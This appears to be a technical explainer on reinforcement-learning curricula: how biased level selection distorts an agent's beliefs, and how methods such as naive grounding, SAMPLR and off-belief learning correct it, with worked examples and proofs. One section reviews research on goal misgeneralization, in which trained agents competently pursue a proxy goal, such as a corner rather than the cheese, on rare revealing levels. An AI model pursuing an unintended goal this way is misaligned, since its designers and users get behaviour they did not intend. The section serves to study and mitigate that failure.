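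The paper's remedy targets ordinary mazes, which the teacher never selects because their regret is at most 0.9, versus 1.0 for the T-shaped ones. The method keeps the agent's behaviour on the T-shaped mazes and then minimises worst-case regret on the rest. The resulting policy is consistent with Bayesian reasoning, but its prior comes from the regret game. It would still guess in the T-shaped mazes, whatever P_dep was.

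### The fruit experiment

Jiang and colleagues built the fruit task in MiniHack, a library for making small environments out of the dungeon game NetHack. Each level has up to eight rooms with locked doors between them, and the agent has 250 steps to get through. It must kick each door a random number of times to open it. It loses health if it kicks a wall by mistake, and dies if it does this too often. An agent that moves at random will rarely see a fruit, so it helps to begin with fewer rooms.

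The experiment compared three ways of choosing levels, with 200 million training steps and ten runs for each. Domain randomization drew every level from the deployment distribution. PLR⊥ could favour particular room layouts and particular choices of the correct fruit. PLR⊥ with naive grounding could favour layouts, but the apple was correct with probability 0.7 in every layout. SAMPLR reduces to PLR⊥ with naive grounding here because the hidden parameter affects only the final reward.

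Domain randomization levelled off at an average return of about 1.0, and PLR⊥ did even worse. Neither agent had learned to eat the banana consistently by the end. With naive grounding, PLR⊥ progressed to levels with more rooms, and the agent solved more complex layouts in testing and came to choose the banana consistently.

Domain randomization used the right odds, but its agent still did badly. At p = 0.7, an agent that always ate one of the fruits would average at least 2.1, even if it chose the apple every time. An average of 1.0 therefore means that the agent ate a fruit in fewer than half of its episodes, so it had not learned to get through the rooms. PLR⊥'s low return must have the same immediate cause, because wrong odds alone could not bring the average below 2.1. But PLR⊥ had a curriculum over rooms, and such a curriculum can work, as the results with naive grounding show. The two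 versions of PLR⊥ differ only in whether the teacher controls the fruit, so that control must explain the difference in their returns.

Plots of the training levels show that under PLR⊥, the share of levels on which the apple was correct swung widely during training, so the better fruit kept changing. Jiang and colleagues had predicted this from the teacher's incentive to maximise regret. A student that always eats the banana has regret of 3 on apple levels and none on banana levels, so the teacher presents apples. If the student switches to apples, its regret on banana levels becomes 10, and the teacher switches back. The experiment therefore mainly shows the effect of shifting odds, which is more severe than the loss of 0.21 at equilibrium.

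In this task, PLR⊥ scored levels by positive value loss, which estimates regret by counting only returns above the student's value estimate. A banana-eating student with a value estimate of 3 gets 7 more than that when the banana is correct. It gets 3 less when the apple is correct, which adds nothing to the score. Banana levels therefore score higher at a point where apple levels have higher true regret. Replay can still change the apple's frequency because the score depends on the hidden fruit, but the swings are not clear evidence that the teacher was following regret.

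Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the apple correct 50% of the time, and again with it correct 30% of the time. The table gives the average returns of an agent that always reaches the fruit, and the factor by which a curriculum would have to multiply the apple's odds to make it the better choice.

| Probability that the apple is correct | Always apple | Always banana | Factor needed to reverse the choice |
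|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 7.8 |

The harm to PLR⊥ shrank as the probability moved away from 10/13, which reduced the advantage of naive grounding. Jiang and colleagues explain that a smaller shift can reverse the choice when the probability is close to 10/13. However, eating the apple instead of the banana also loses less reward near 10/13. The loss is 0.9 per episode at a probability of 0.7 and 6.1 at 0.3. A large bias can therefore do more damage in a task where the right choice looks obvious. All three probabilities tested were below 10/13, so the experiment did not cover a deployment distribution that favours the apple.

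### When the learner itself deteriorates

A curriculum can also go wrong without teaching the agent the wrong probabilities. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* examines whether agents remain able to learn over long training runs. The experiments use Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks, usually with two billion steps and five runs per method. Under PLR, the networks' weights kept growing. On the most complex tasks, the value network also became worse at ranking situations by their eventual return, and its internal representations of different situations became more alike. PLR kept giving high priority to levels that the agent rarely solved.

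The researchers then changed the learner and kept the curriculum rule the same. They limited the size of the value network's weights after each update and had the network predict probabilities for a set of value ranges instead of a single number. Agents with both changes solved more tasks. When training on the simplest tasks continued from two to five billion steps, the unmodified agent's return fell, while the modified agent's return kept rising.

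There is some evidence that changing the training distribution worsens the deterioration. When training went from simple tasks to medium ones and back again, the unmodified agent lost much of what it had gained on the medium tasks, and the modified agent kept more of it. However, the paper does not claim that adaptive replay, which constantly changes the distribution, causes the deterioration. The same two modifications also helped under domain randomization, where the distribution of levels is fixed.

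Unstable learning may have contributed to PLR⊥'s poor results in the fruit task, since its agent had to adjust to changing odds. But more stable learning would not remove the bias. If the apple is correct on 80% of training levels, a value network that learns perfectly from those levels will still rate the apple above the banana.

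## Why is it not enough to draw the hidden parameters from the deployment distribution?

If a curriculum teaches the agent wrong odds, an obvious remedy is to take the hidden parameters out of the teacher's control, which is what naive grounding does. The teacher still chooses the visible parameters θ_v, such as the shape of the track, but on every level a random draw from the deployment distribution sets the hidden ones, θ_h. The training distribution is then

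P_train(θ_v, θ_h) = P_train(θ_v) P_dep(θ_h | θ_v)

Jiang and colleagues draw the hidden parameters from P_dep(θ_h), which is equivalent to drawing them conditional on the visible parameters if the two are independent. But if tree-lined roads are icier in deployment, the draw for ice has to depend on whether the road has trees.

The hidden parameters must also be redrawn each time a level is replayed. Suppose PLR⊥ stores a track whose score was high because it happened to be icy. If the buffer kept the ice along with the track's shape, replaying the level would make ice too common again.

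### Why the best policy is the right one

A biased curriculum leaves the posterior correct if it over-represents every setting consistent with the history by the same factor. Naive grounding meets this condition once the history has revealed θ_v, because the factor is then P_train(θ_v) / P_dep(θ_v), which does not depend on the hidden parameters. V_train then equals V_dep for every policy, so the same policies maximise both.

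The argument requires the designer to sort the parameters correctly. The position of the goal in a maze, for example, counts as hidden because the agent must choose its first turn without knowing it. The designer therefore has to give up control of every parameter that can matter to a decision the agent makes before it knows that parameter's value.

### When the method costs nothing

In the fruit task, which fruit is correct makes no difference until the agent eats. The rooms and doors are the same either way, so a teacher that controlled the fruit could not give the agent extra practice at getting through them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that naive grounding loses nothing when the hidden parameter affects only the final transition, and it did well in their experiment.

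This also assumes that the final reward is not both rare and very large. If the banana were correct on one level in 10,000 and gave a reward of 50,000 there, eating it would be worth 5 on average, more than the apple's maximum reward. But an agent might eat thousands of bananas before it got any reward from one.

### How rare is a very icy track?

In Jiang and colleagues' simulator, the car can neither accelerate nor brake on an icy tile, so one patch of ice changes the car's position and speed at every later step. The agent can practise some situations, such as crossing a long stretch of ice, only when certain values of the hidden parameters are drawn.

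The ice rate q follows a Beta(1, 15) distribution, which has density 15(1 − q)¹⁴. Integrating from x to 1 gives

P(q > x) = (1 − x)¹⁵

| Ice rate above | Frequency in deployment | Expected number in 40,000 tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 track in 28 | 1,407 |
| 0.4 | 1 track in 2,100 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 1 track in 930,000 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 1 track in 30 billion | 0.000001 |

With PLR⊥, the agent learns from even fewer of these tracks because it trains only on replayed levels. At the replay rate of one half that Jiang and colleagues used for racing, it would learn from about nine or ten of the 19 tracks. A teacher that drew ice rates uniformly would give 60% of tracks an ice rate above 0.4.

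One tile in 16 has ice, but long runs of icy tiles are rare. The probability that the next k tiles are all icy is the average of q^k, which for this distribution is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose k items from 15 + k. This is 1/136 for two tiles and 1/15,504 for five. If all ice rates were equally likely, the probability of five icy tiles in a row would be 1/6.

Under naive grounding, the teacher can still influence what the car practises when there is ice, by choosing bends where a slide is hard to recover from.

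### What a good average can conceal

Suppose a policy's average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, and that with probability p an episode reaches a history that shows heavy ice. Let L be the average return that the policy loses from then on, compared with the grounded policy. Leaving discounting aside, switching to the grounded policy at those points would raise the overall average by pL. No change can raise it by more than ε, so

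L ≤ ε/p

For a rare event this bound is very weak. A complete lap in the racing simulator earns 1,000 points, less 0.1 for every time step. If heavy ice occurs in one episode in 2,000, a policy that averages half a point below the best could lose up to 1,000 points, the value of the whole lap, in each icy episode. An experimenter would be unlikely to notice a half-point difference, because the standard errors in Jiang and colleagues' results under the deployment distribution are at least 6 points.

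Training stops while ε is still positive, and the remaining error can be concentrated in situations the agent has hardly practised. The objective is not the cause, because L is zero when ε is zero, however small p is. On the icy race tracks, naive grounding matched SAMPLR under the deployment distribution but did worse when there was much more ice.

*Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in a task where nothing important was hidden. The agent had to respond correctly to 50 objects in a simulated playroom, and a few appeared far more often than the rest. Its performance looked almost perfect on the training distribution, but it acted correctly with the ten rarest objects less than 60% of the time. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers usually test an agent on the distribution it trained on, where failures in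 rare situations hardly affect the score.

Other learning objectives, memory systems and auxiliary training tasks could each bring moderate improvements on rare cases, but the agents still did substantially worse than agents that had trained on all the cases equally often. Equal practice is safe in those experiments because the agent can see which object it is dealing with. Naive grounding rules out equal practice for hidden ice, because it requires ice to appear in training as often as it does in deployment.

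A different kind of learner might make better use of the few examples. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet and André, 2021) studied an agent that must find a partner to cooperate with when most candidates will refuse any offer. Methods that follow the gradient of expected reward did worse as willing partners became rarer, because they had little gradient information to follow. An evolution strategy, which searches over whole policies without using that gradient, was unaffected. But an evolution strategy would still need icy tracks to compare its policies on, and 40,000 draws from P_dep would probably include none with an ice rate above 0.6.

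### Learning the wrong goal

Rarity can also leave an agent with the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2022) provided the first explicit experimental demonstrations.

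*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, works out how rare revealing levels must be for this to happen. In one of its examples, the true goal is for a mouse to reach the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A proxy goal, reaching the corner, leads to the same behaviour on most levels. A level is revealing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible on that level. On all other levels, any policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the true goal.

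Scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of revealing levels in training and β the larger share in deployment. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy that

- comes within ε of the best average return in training,
- pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and
- falls more than βC short of the best true return in deployment.

To prove it, take a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere and loses more than C on each revealing level. In training it loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each revealing level, so its average loss is at most α, which is at most ε. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of levels. This is the ε/p argument again with p = α, since α ≤ ε makes ε/α at least 1, which is the whole range of returns.

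This policy's average loss in deployment would also be at most ε if revealing levels were as rare there as in training. Naive grounding keeps the hidden parameters at their deployment frequencies, so an agent that trains well this way can do badly in rare cases but still do well on average. Its average performance drops if those cases become common, for example if the car moves to a colder country.

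If training includes no revealing levels, even a perfect optimiser may learn the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a lemma for the case where two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but very different ones elsewhere. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal everywhere is then optimal throughout training, so further training on those situations would never penalise it.

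Both results show only that misgeneralization is possible, not which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes. They trained some agents on two different objects in succession, then had each agent choose between pairs of objects. Shape tended to influence the choices more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. The likelihood that an agent learns a proxy goal therefore depends on how noticeable the proxy is and what the agent learned earlier, as well as how rare the revealing levels are.

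### Does minimax regret prevent it?

A teacher that searches for high-regret levels should find the revealing ones, because an agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that a policy whose worst-case expected regret is within ε of the smallest achievable has an average return within ε of the best possible on every distribution over the available levels, and this bound does not depend on p.

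The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is on. A single policy can then act optimally on every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε also has regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, and in this setting its regret on a mixture equals its shortfall from the best average return. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best average return on every distribution is within ε of minimax regret. If the teacher's choice of levels at an approximate equilibrium is up to δ short of the maximum regret, the bound becomes ε + δ.

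To test how far this holds in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on three maze tasks and varied the share of revealing levels in the underlying distribution from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on levels that were nearly all revealing.

- In the first task, the cheese is usually in the corner.
- In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
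- In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests but gets a reward only for the chests. Keys are usually scarce, and on revealing levels they are plentiful, so a mouse that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting them.

The experiments compared domain randomization with PLR⊥ and with ACCEL, a method that extends PLR⊥ by making small random edits to its stored levels. One version of each curriculum estimated regret from the best return so far on the level, and the other used the level's true best return, which the experimenters calculated.

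| Task | Domain randomization | Curricula with estimated best return | ACCEL with true best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | fails below about 10% | succeed at 1% | succeeds at every share tested above zero |
| Cheese on a dish | fails below about 1% | succeed at some shares where domain randomization fails | succeeds at every share tested above zero |
| Keys and chests | fails below about 10% | ACCEL does worse than domain randomization | succeeds at every share tested above zero |

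Agents that failed still did well on ordinary levels, and on revealing levels they did well at the proxy goal, so their failures did not come from general incompetence. The threshold also varies with the task. Di Langosco and colleagues had found that making 2% of levels revealing was enough in a coin-collecting game.

Longer training reduces the error, but it is an inefficient substitute for choosing the right levels. In one experiment on the dish task with 0.1% revealing levels, domain randomization gradually stopped failing when training continued past 200 million steps. The extra training helped less when revealing levels were rarer. Even after 1.5 billion steps, domain randomization was less robust than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

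The results also depend on how the agent receives its observations. In the main version of the dish task, six input channels show the position of the dish and only one shows the cheese, to make the dish more prominent. With one channel for each, every method was fairly robust even when revealing levels were rare. The thresholds in the table therefore depend as much on these particular tasks as on the methods.

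The curricula failed for two reasons. First, they relied on random draws to produce revealing levels. PLR⊥ can't replay a revealing level until one has been drawn, and the edits in the main version of ACCEL never turned an ordinary level into a revealing one. With edits that could, ACCEL succeeded even when the underlying distribution had no revealing levels. Second, their regret estimates were poor. Revealing levels of the keys task have few chests, so the agent seldom gets a high return by chance, and the best return so far understates what is possible.

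### When the agent cannot see the level

The mouse can see where the cheese is, so naive grounding would let a teacher move the cheese as often as it liked. A car that can't see the ice is in a different position, and Theorem 2 does not apply to it as it stands. In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to agents that see only part of the level. The guarantee weakens from ε to ε + g, where

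g = (smallest achievable worst-case regret) − (smallest achievable regret under P_dep)

The earlier example of a single stretch of road shows how large g can be. If the car drives fast with probability x, its regret is 6(1 − x) on a dry stretch and 24x on an icy one. The larger of the two is smallest at x = 0.2, where both equal 4.8. In deployment, with ice on 5% of stretches, always driving fast has an average regret of only 0.05 × 24 = 1.2, so g = 3.6. The minimax regret policy does lose that much, because it drives slowly four times out of five and earns 0.2 × 8.5 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.9 on average, compared with 8.5 for always driving fast.

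Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like the one in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* could address this limitation. That refinement would not help on this stretch of road, because it leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged on levels with the maximum regret, which here include both the dry and icy versions.

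## How can each update be corrected while the training episodes stay biased?

A biased curriculum changes which histories the agent reaches, which is useful, and the odds by which it judges its options after each one, which is harmful. Jiang and colleagues separate the two effects with the objective

J(π) = E_{h∼D} [V_dep(π | h)]

where D is the distribution of histories that occur in training. A curriculum with extra ice gives more weight to histories that contain skids, but it does not alter the grounded value of any history.

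Suppose every car taps its brakes before choosing a speed, and the curriculum puts ice on half the stretches. The wheels then slip on 45% of stretches in training, compared with 13.5% in deployment. The policy of driving slowly after a slip and fast otherwise has an objective value of 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 9.65 = 7.11 with the training frequencies and 8.89 with the deployment frequencies. The best speed after each result of the tap is the same in both cases.

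When D is the deployment distribution of histories, the objective reduces to the ordinary deployment return. Take the histories that π produces in its first t steps. By Bayes' rule, P_dep(h) P_dep(θ | h) = P_dep(θ) P(h | θ), so

Σ_h P_dep(h) V_dep(π | h) = Σ_θ P_dep(θ) Σ_h P(h | θ) V(π | h, θ)

The right-hand side is the expected return remaining after the policy has run for t steps on a level drawn at its deployment frequency. At t = 0, this is the expected return of the whole episode.

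### A fictitious transition, step by step

Calculating the grounded value exactly would mean averaging over every possible setting of the hidden parameters at every step, so Jiang and colleagues use random samples instead. Suppose a car is on a training track with ice on half its tiles, and four of the ten tiles it has crossed were icy. The next update works as follows.

1. Calculate the posterior for the ice rate from the deployment distribution, which is Beta(5, 21), and draw one rate from it, say 0.15.
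2. Copy the car's exact position and motion into a second simulator with the same track. Leave the crossed tiles as they are, and redraw the ice on all the others with probability 0.15 per tile.
3. Let the agent choose an action, apply it in the second simulator, and record the reward r′ and the next state.
4. Update the agent with this reward and next state. Meanwhile, apply the action in the first simulator too, where the episode continues on the original icy track.

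The step recorded in the second simulator is a fictitious transition. The belief model is the component that supplies its starting state, which it samples from

P_dep(s | h) = Σ_θ P_dep(s | h, θ) P_dep(θ | h)

The method draws θ′ from the grounded posterior, then draws a state consistent with both θ′ and the history. In the racing simulator, the only unknown part of the state is the ice ahead, so it is enough to copy the car's state and redraw the tiles. Ice does not appear in the agent's observation, so the current observation is the same in both simulators and the same action makes sense in both.

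The next table applies this to the single stretch of road, again with ice on half the training levels. It shows how many of 1,000 runs reach each history and the average reward the agent would then record for driving fast.

| History | Runs in deployment | Runs in training | Average reward, real transitions | Average reward, fictitious transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tap yet | 1,000 | 1,000 | −5.0 | 8.5 |
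| Tap, no slip | 865 | 550 | 4.5 | 9.7 |
| Tap, slip | 135 | 450 | −16.7 | 1.1 |

The agent practises what to do after a slip more than three times as often as it would on deployment levels, but the average reward it records there still equals the deployment average.

The episode continues on the original track so that the car still gets into long slides. If it continued in the second simulator, with new draws from the posterior at each step, the histories would follow the deployment distribution and long icy stretches would be as rare as under naive grounding. Redrawing the tiles ahead does not undo a slide that has already begun, because that slide is part of the history. The agent therefore gets many updates that start in the middle of a slide, each with a road ahead that is only as icy as the evidence so far implies.

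### The SAMPLR algorithm

SAMPLR adds fictitious transitions to PLR⊥. As in PLR⊥, in each episode the agent either replays a level stored in a buffer or tries a new one without training on it. In the racing experiments, the buffer held 500 tracks.

On a replayed level, SAMPLR generates a fictitious transition at every step and trains the agent on these instead of the real ones.

SAMPLR also calculates the scores from fictitious transitions, which limits what the teacher can select for. In the fruit task, the fictitious transition redraws the correct fruit when the agent eats, so the fruit stored with the level does not affect the score. The teacher therefore cannot favour apple levels or banana levels, and SAMPLR reduces to naive grounding. On a race track, the ice still affects the score through the histories it produces. A long icy stretch makes the car slide, and its value estimates may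 be far from correct during a slide.

SAMPLR needs a simulator that it can set to a particular state in the middle of an episode, a stronger requirement than PLR⊥'s, which is only to start a stored level from the beginning. Jiang and colleagues argue that most simulators used in reinforcement learning allow such resets or can easily be adapted. Where that is impossible, a learned model of the environment might replace the second simulator, but they left this to future work. SAMPLR also needs P_dep for the hidden parameters, or at least an estimate of it.

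Running two simulators takes longer. Five million training steps of car racing took 42 hours with SAMPLR and about 24 hours with each of the other methods.

### The error from one step

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms learn from the temporal-difference error, which compares the value predicted before a step with the reward received plus the value predicted afterwards. For a fictitious transition it is

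δ = r′ + γV(h′) − V(h)

where V is the network's estimate and h′ is the history extended by the action and the fictitious observation. A positive δ makes the agent more likely to repeat the action.

This is the standard order of the terms, as in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015). Jiang and colleagues print the two value terms in reverse order and leave out the discount. Jiang's thesis repeats the reversed version in its chapter on SAMPLR, although an earlier chapter gives the standard order. The reversal is almost certainly a misprint. Under the printed formula, a step with no reward from a situation worth 4 to one worth 9 would have an error of −5, so the agent would learn to avoid improving its position.

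The fictitious transition has to supply the next state as well as the reward. Suppose the network already has the correct grounded values for the situations after a tap. With fictitious next states, it learns that tapping is worth 8.89, which is more than the 8.5 from driving fast straight away. With real next states from the biased levels, slips are too common, and tapping appears to be worth only 7.11, so the agent would wrongly skip the tap.

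If V is the exact grounded value of the current policy, the average of δ over fictitious transitions is the grounded advantage of the action. The advantage is how much more the action is worth than the policy's average behaviour after the same history. Schulman and colleagues show the corresponding result for ordinary transitions and note that a one-step error generally biases policy updates when V is inexact.

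### Adding up the errors from several steps

To depend less on V, SAMPLR's underlying learning algorithm adds up the errors from later steps too, using a method that Schulman and colleagues call generalized advantage estimation:

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0 uses only the first error, and higher values give later errors more weight. Jiang and colleagues used λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 for racing.

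On an ordinary trajectory with λ = 1, most of the value estimates cancel. The first two errors add up to

δ_t + γδ_{t+1} = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²V(h_{t+2}) − V(h_t)

because V(h_{t+1}) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the sum continues to the end of the episode, only the rewards and V(h_t) remain. As V(h_t) does not depend on the action taken at step t, Schulman and colleagues find that errors in V cause no bias in the policy update.

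Fictitious transitions break this cancellation. The first error contains V(h′_{t+1}), where h′_{t+1} comes from the second simulator. The next error starts from h_{t+1}, which the car reached on the biased training level. The sum therefore keeps an extra term,

γ[V(h′_{t+1}) − V(h_{t+1})]

This introduces no bias if V is the exact grounded value of the current policy. After any history, that value equals the average of r′ + γV(h′) over the policy's actions and the grounded posterior. Each later error therefore averages to zero, however the curriculum brought the car to that point. The later errors add noise, but the sum still averages to the grounded advantage.

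Now suppose V is wrong by an amount e(h) after history h. Apart from a term that is the same for every action, the average error in the advantage estimate begins

γE_dep[e(h_{t+1})] − γλE_train[e(h_{t+1})] + …

where E_dep averages over the next histories that the grounded posterior predicts and E_train averages over those that occur in biased training. In ordinary training the two distributions are the same, so these terms cancel at λ = 1. Here they differ, and some of the error in V remains even then.

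The brake tap shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the network values the situation after a slip at 0 instead of 4, and its other estimates are correct. Without discounting, and if the car drives slowly after a slip and fast otherwise, the first error implies that tapping is worth 0.135 × 0 + 0.865 × 9.65 = 8.35, which is 0.54 too low. After a slip the car earns 4, so the next error is +4. On deployment levels this happens 13.5% of the time, which adds the missing 0.54 on average. On the biased levels it happens 45% of the time and adds 1.8 on average.

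| Estimated value of tapping | λ = 0 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transitions on deployment levels | 8.35 | 8.84 | 8.89 |
| Fictitious transitions on biased levels | 8.35 | 9.97 | 10.15 |

The correct value of tapping is 8.89. If tapping carried a penalty of 1, it would be worth 7.89, and the car should drive fast without tapping, which is worth 8.5. But the estimate at λ = 0.9, with the penalty included, would be 8.97, so the agent would learn to tap. This mistake should fade as the network learns the correct value after a slip, and the curriculum provides many slips to learn from. Until then, errors in the situations that the curriculum over-represents count too much.

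Whether the network's estimates settle on the right values is a separate matter, since it learns from the same sums. Harutyunyan, Bellemare and colleagues (2016), in *Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections*, analyse a closely related procedure. They estimate the value of one policy from trajectories that a different policy generated, correcting each temporal-difference error for the policy of interest and then adding up the errors along the uncorrected trajectory. The correct values are a fixed point of this procedure, because every corrected error averages to zero there. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to them if

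λε < (1 − γ)/γ

where ε is the largest total difference, in any state, between the two policies' action probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 2.

Their theorem is about a mismatch between policies, but the same algebra applies to the mismatch between environments that a curriculum creates if ε measures the difference between the probabilities of the next history in training and under the grounded posterior. With the racing values of λ and γ, ε would have to be below about 0.011. For the brake tap it is 0.63, because slips are 31.5 percentage points more common in training and non-slips are 31.5 points less common.

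The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A history grows with every step, so it cannot recur within an episode. If episodes have a maximum length and a table stores a separate value for each history, repeated updates first correct the values just before the end, then those one step earlier, and so on back to the start. This works for any ε, as long as training keeps visiting every history that matters. SAMPLR uses a neural network, where an update for one history can also change the values of others, so neither argument guarantees convergence.

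The errors would again cancel in the usual way if the fictitious trajectory were longer. The second simulator could draw the hidden parameters once and then follow the policy for several steps without returning to the training level, but each real step would then require several simulated ones.

### Where the idea came from

Jiang and colleagues adapted fictitious transitions from research on cooperation between agents. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem that agents trained together often develop arbitrary conventions. In the card game Hanabi, for example, two agents might come to use a hint about red cards to mean "play your second card", which would confuse a human or an agent from another training run.

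Off-Belief Learning makes an agent interpret its partner's past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, and expect everyone to follow the learned policy π₁ from now on. The value of a history h is

V^{π₀→π₁}(h) = E[V^{π₁}(τ)], with τ drawn from P(τ | h, π₀)

where τ is the full sequence of events, including what the agent could not see. If π₀ picks actions at random, the partner's choices reveal nothing about its private information, and their probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule. What the rules of the game guarantee remains. If a hint identifies a card as green, the card is green even if the partner chose the hint at random. *The Convention Gap* (2026), which studies cooperation between people and AI in Hanabi, likewise describes past actions as carrying almost no information beyond their literal content for such an agent.

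Hu and colleagues get these beliefs by letting the agents play π₁, sampling a possible state from a belief model that assumes π₀, and simulating play from there until the agent's next turn. The simplest way would be to have the agents play π₀ up to some point and π₁ afterwards, but they point out that random play would rarely reach the situations that matter to π₁, so learning would be slow. Naive grounding has the same weakness when ice is rare.

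A small guessing game shows the effect. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob does not. Alice can signal with a light bulb, end the game for a reward of 1, or remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, which gives a reward of −5. Bob can guess, which gives the pair a reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or end the game for a reward of 0.5.

If Bob treats the light as a random action, both pets remain equally likely and a guess is worth zero on average, so he takes the 0.5. Alice expects this, so signalling is worth less to her than ending the game. If she removes the barrier, Bob will guess correctly and they earn 10 − 5 = 5. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning found this solution in all ten runs and earned 5 in every pairing, including those between different runs. Agents trained by ordinary self-play used the light. When Hu and colleagues paired these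 agents across runs, their codes matched about half the time. They earned 10 when the codes matched and lost 10 when they did not.

The distinction between past and future matters because an Alice who expected Bob to keep acting at random would gain nothing by showing him the pet, and would end the game for a reward of 1. Hu and colleagues saw this behavior in agents trained to respond to a random partner.

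In two-player Hanabi, each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and the maximum score is 25. The table gives average scores from five training runs per method, except for SAD, an earlier self-play method. For SAD, Hu and colleagues used 12 existing agents with different networks. Other-Play prevents conventions based on interchangeable features, such as card colours.

| Training method | With itself | With agents from other runs | With an imitator of human players |
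|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents are trained as if past actions were random, and agents at each later level are trained as if their partner had followed the policy from the level before. Because they give up conventions, level 1 agents score about three points lower when they play with copies of themselves, but they do almost as well with agents from other runs as with those copies. Agents at later levels recover the lost points by adding conventions that they derive in much the same way in every run.

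Jiang and colleagues treat the teacher in a curriculum as a co-player whose only move in an episode is to choose the level. The hidden parameters correspond to the partner's private information, and P_dep takes the place of π₀. The student interprets the teacher's move as if the teacher had drawn the hidden parameters from P_dep, regardless of why it actually chose the level. Without this correction, the student can learn something like a convention with the teacher. For example, if the curriculum puts extra ice on tree-lined roads, the student can learn to read trees as a signal for ice, even though only this teacher uses that signal.

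### Networks with memory

Fictitious transitions complicate training for a recurrent network, which updates an internal summary of the history at each step. Normally, the learning algorithm can pass a recorded episode through the network once and get the value at every step. With fictitious transitions, the next observation at each step is not the recorded one, so the algorithm has to evaluate each fictitious next history separately.

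Hu and colleagues did this during play and stored the resulting targets with the real trajectory. Stored targets can become outdated as the network changes, but their system used each trajectory only four or five times before discarding it, and they found training fairly stable. They also fed the network's memory only information that both players could see, which kept its input consistent between real and fictitious transitions. They used one-step targets for Off-Belief Learning and three-step targets for their other agents.

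The driving agent that Jiang and colleagues trained has no memory. It chooses each action from a single image of the nearby track and a dashboard showing its latest action and its return so far. This avoids the complication, but the agent can't choose a different action after each history. When many histories lead to the same image, the agent's best action depends on the average of their grounded values. The weights in that average come from D, so some of the curriculum's bias can return.

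For example, suppose that all ice rates are equally common in training and the car has crossed ten tiles. On average, five were icy, so the mean of the grounded posterior, (1 + N₊)/26, averages 6/26, or about 0.23. In deployment it averages 0.06. With the earlier payoffs, driving fast over the next tile appears to be worth 3.1 to an agent that remembers nothing about the ice, so the agent drives slowly, which is worth 4. In deployment, driving fast would be worth 8.1 on average. An agent that remembered the ten tiles would drive fast if four or fewer had been icy and slowly otherwise.

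## What has been proved about the corrected policy, and under which assumptions?

Jiang and colleagues give two proofs about a student that maximises the grounded objective J(π), the average of V_dep(π | h) over the histories D that occur in training. According to Remark 1, which holds under fairly mild conditions, this student acts optimally for deployment after every history that training covers. Theorem 1 adds a separate guarantee for each level, however rare, provided that the teacher selects levels by regret, but the theorem is false under the usual definition of regret.

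### Optimal after every history that training covers

Write V*_dep(h) for the highest grounded value that any policy can achieve after h. One grounded policy, π̄, achieves this after all histories at once. To construct it, choose the best action after the longest histories first, then work backwards. An action that is best later on remains best when judged from an earlier point, because the later posterior is just the earlier one updated by Bayes' rule. For any other policy π,

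J(π̄) − J(π) = Σ_h D(h) [V*_dep(h) − V_dep(π | h)]

No term in this sum is negative. If π also maximises J, the sum is zero, so every term is zero, and π achieves V*_dep(h) wherever D(h) > 0. Jiang and colleagues argue more briefly that because a policy can respond to each history separately, it can be optimised for each one separately.

The proof assumes a policy that can respond to each history separately. The racing agent has no memory, so Remark 1 does not directly apply to it.

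D must also stay the same for all the policies under comparison. Suppose tapping the brakes carries a penalty of 0.5. Tapping is then worth 8.39, less than the 8.5 from driving fast straight away. But a car that taps then faces a second decision, worth 8.89 on average in deployment because the penalty has already been subtracted. If we scored each car by the average over the histories it visits, the car that taps would get (8.39 + 8.89)/2 = 8.64 and appear better.

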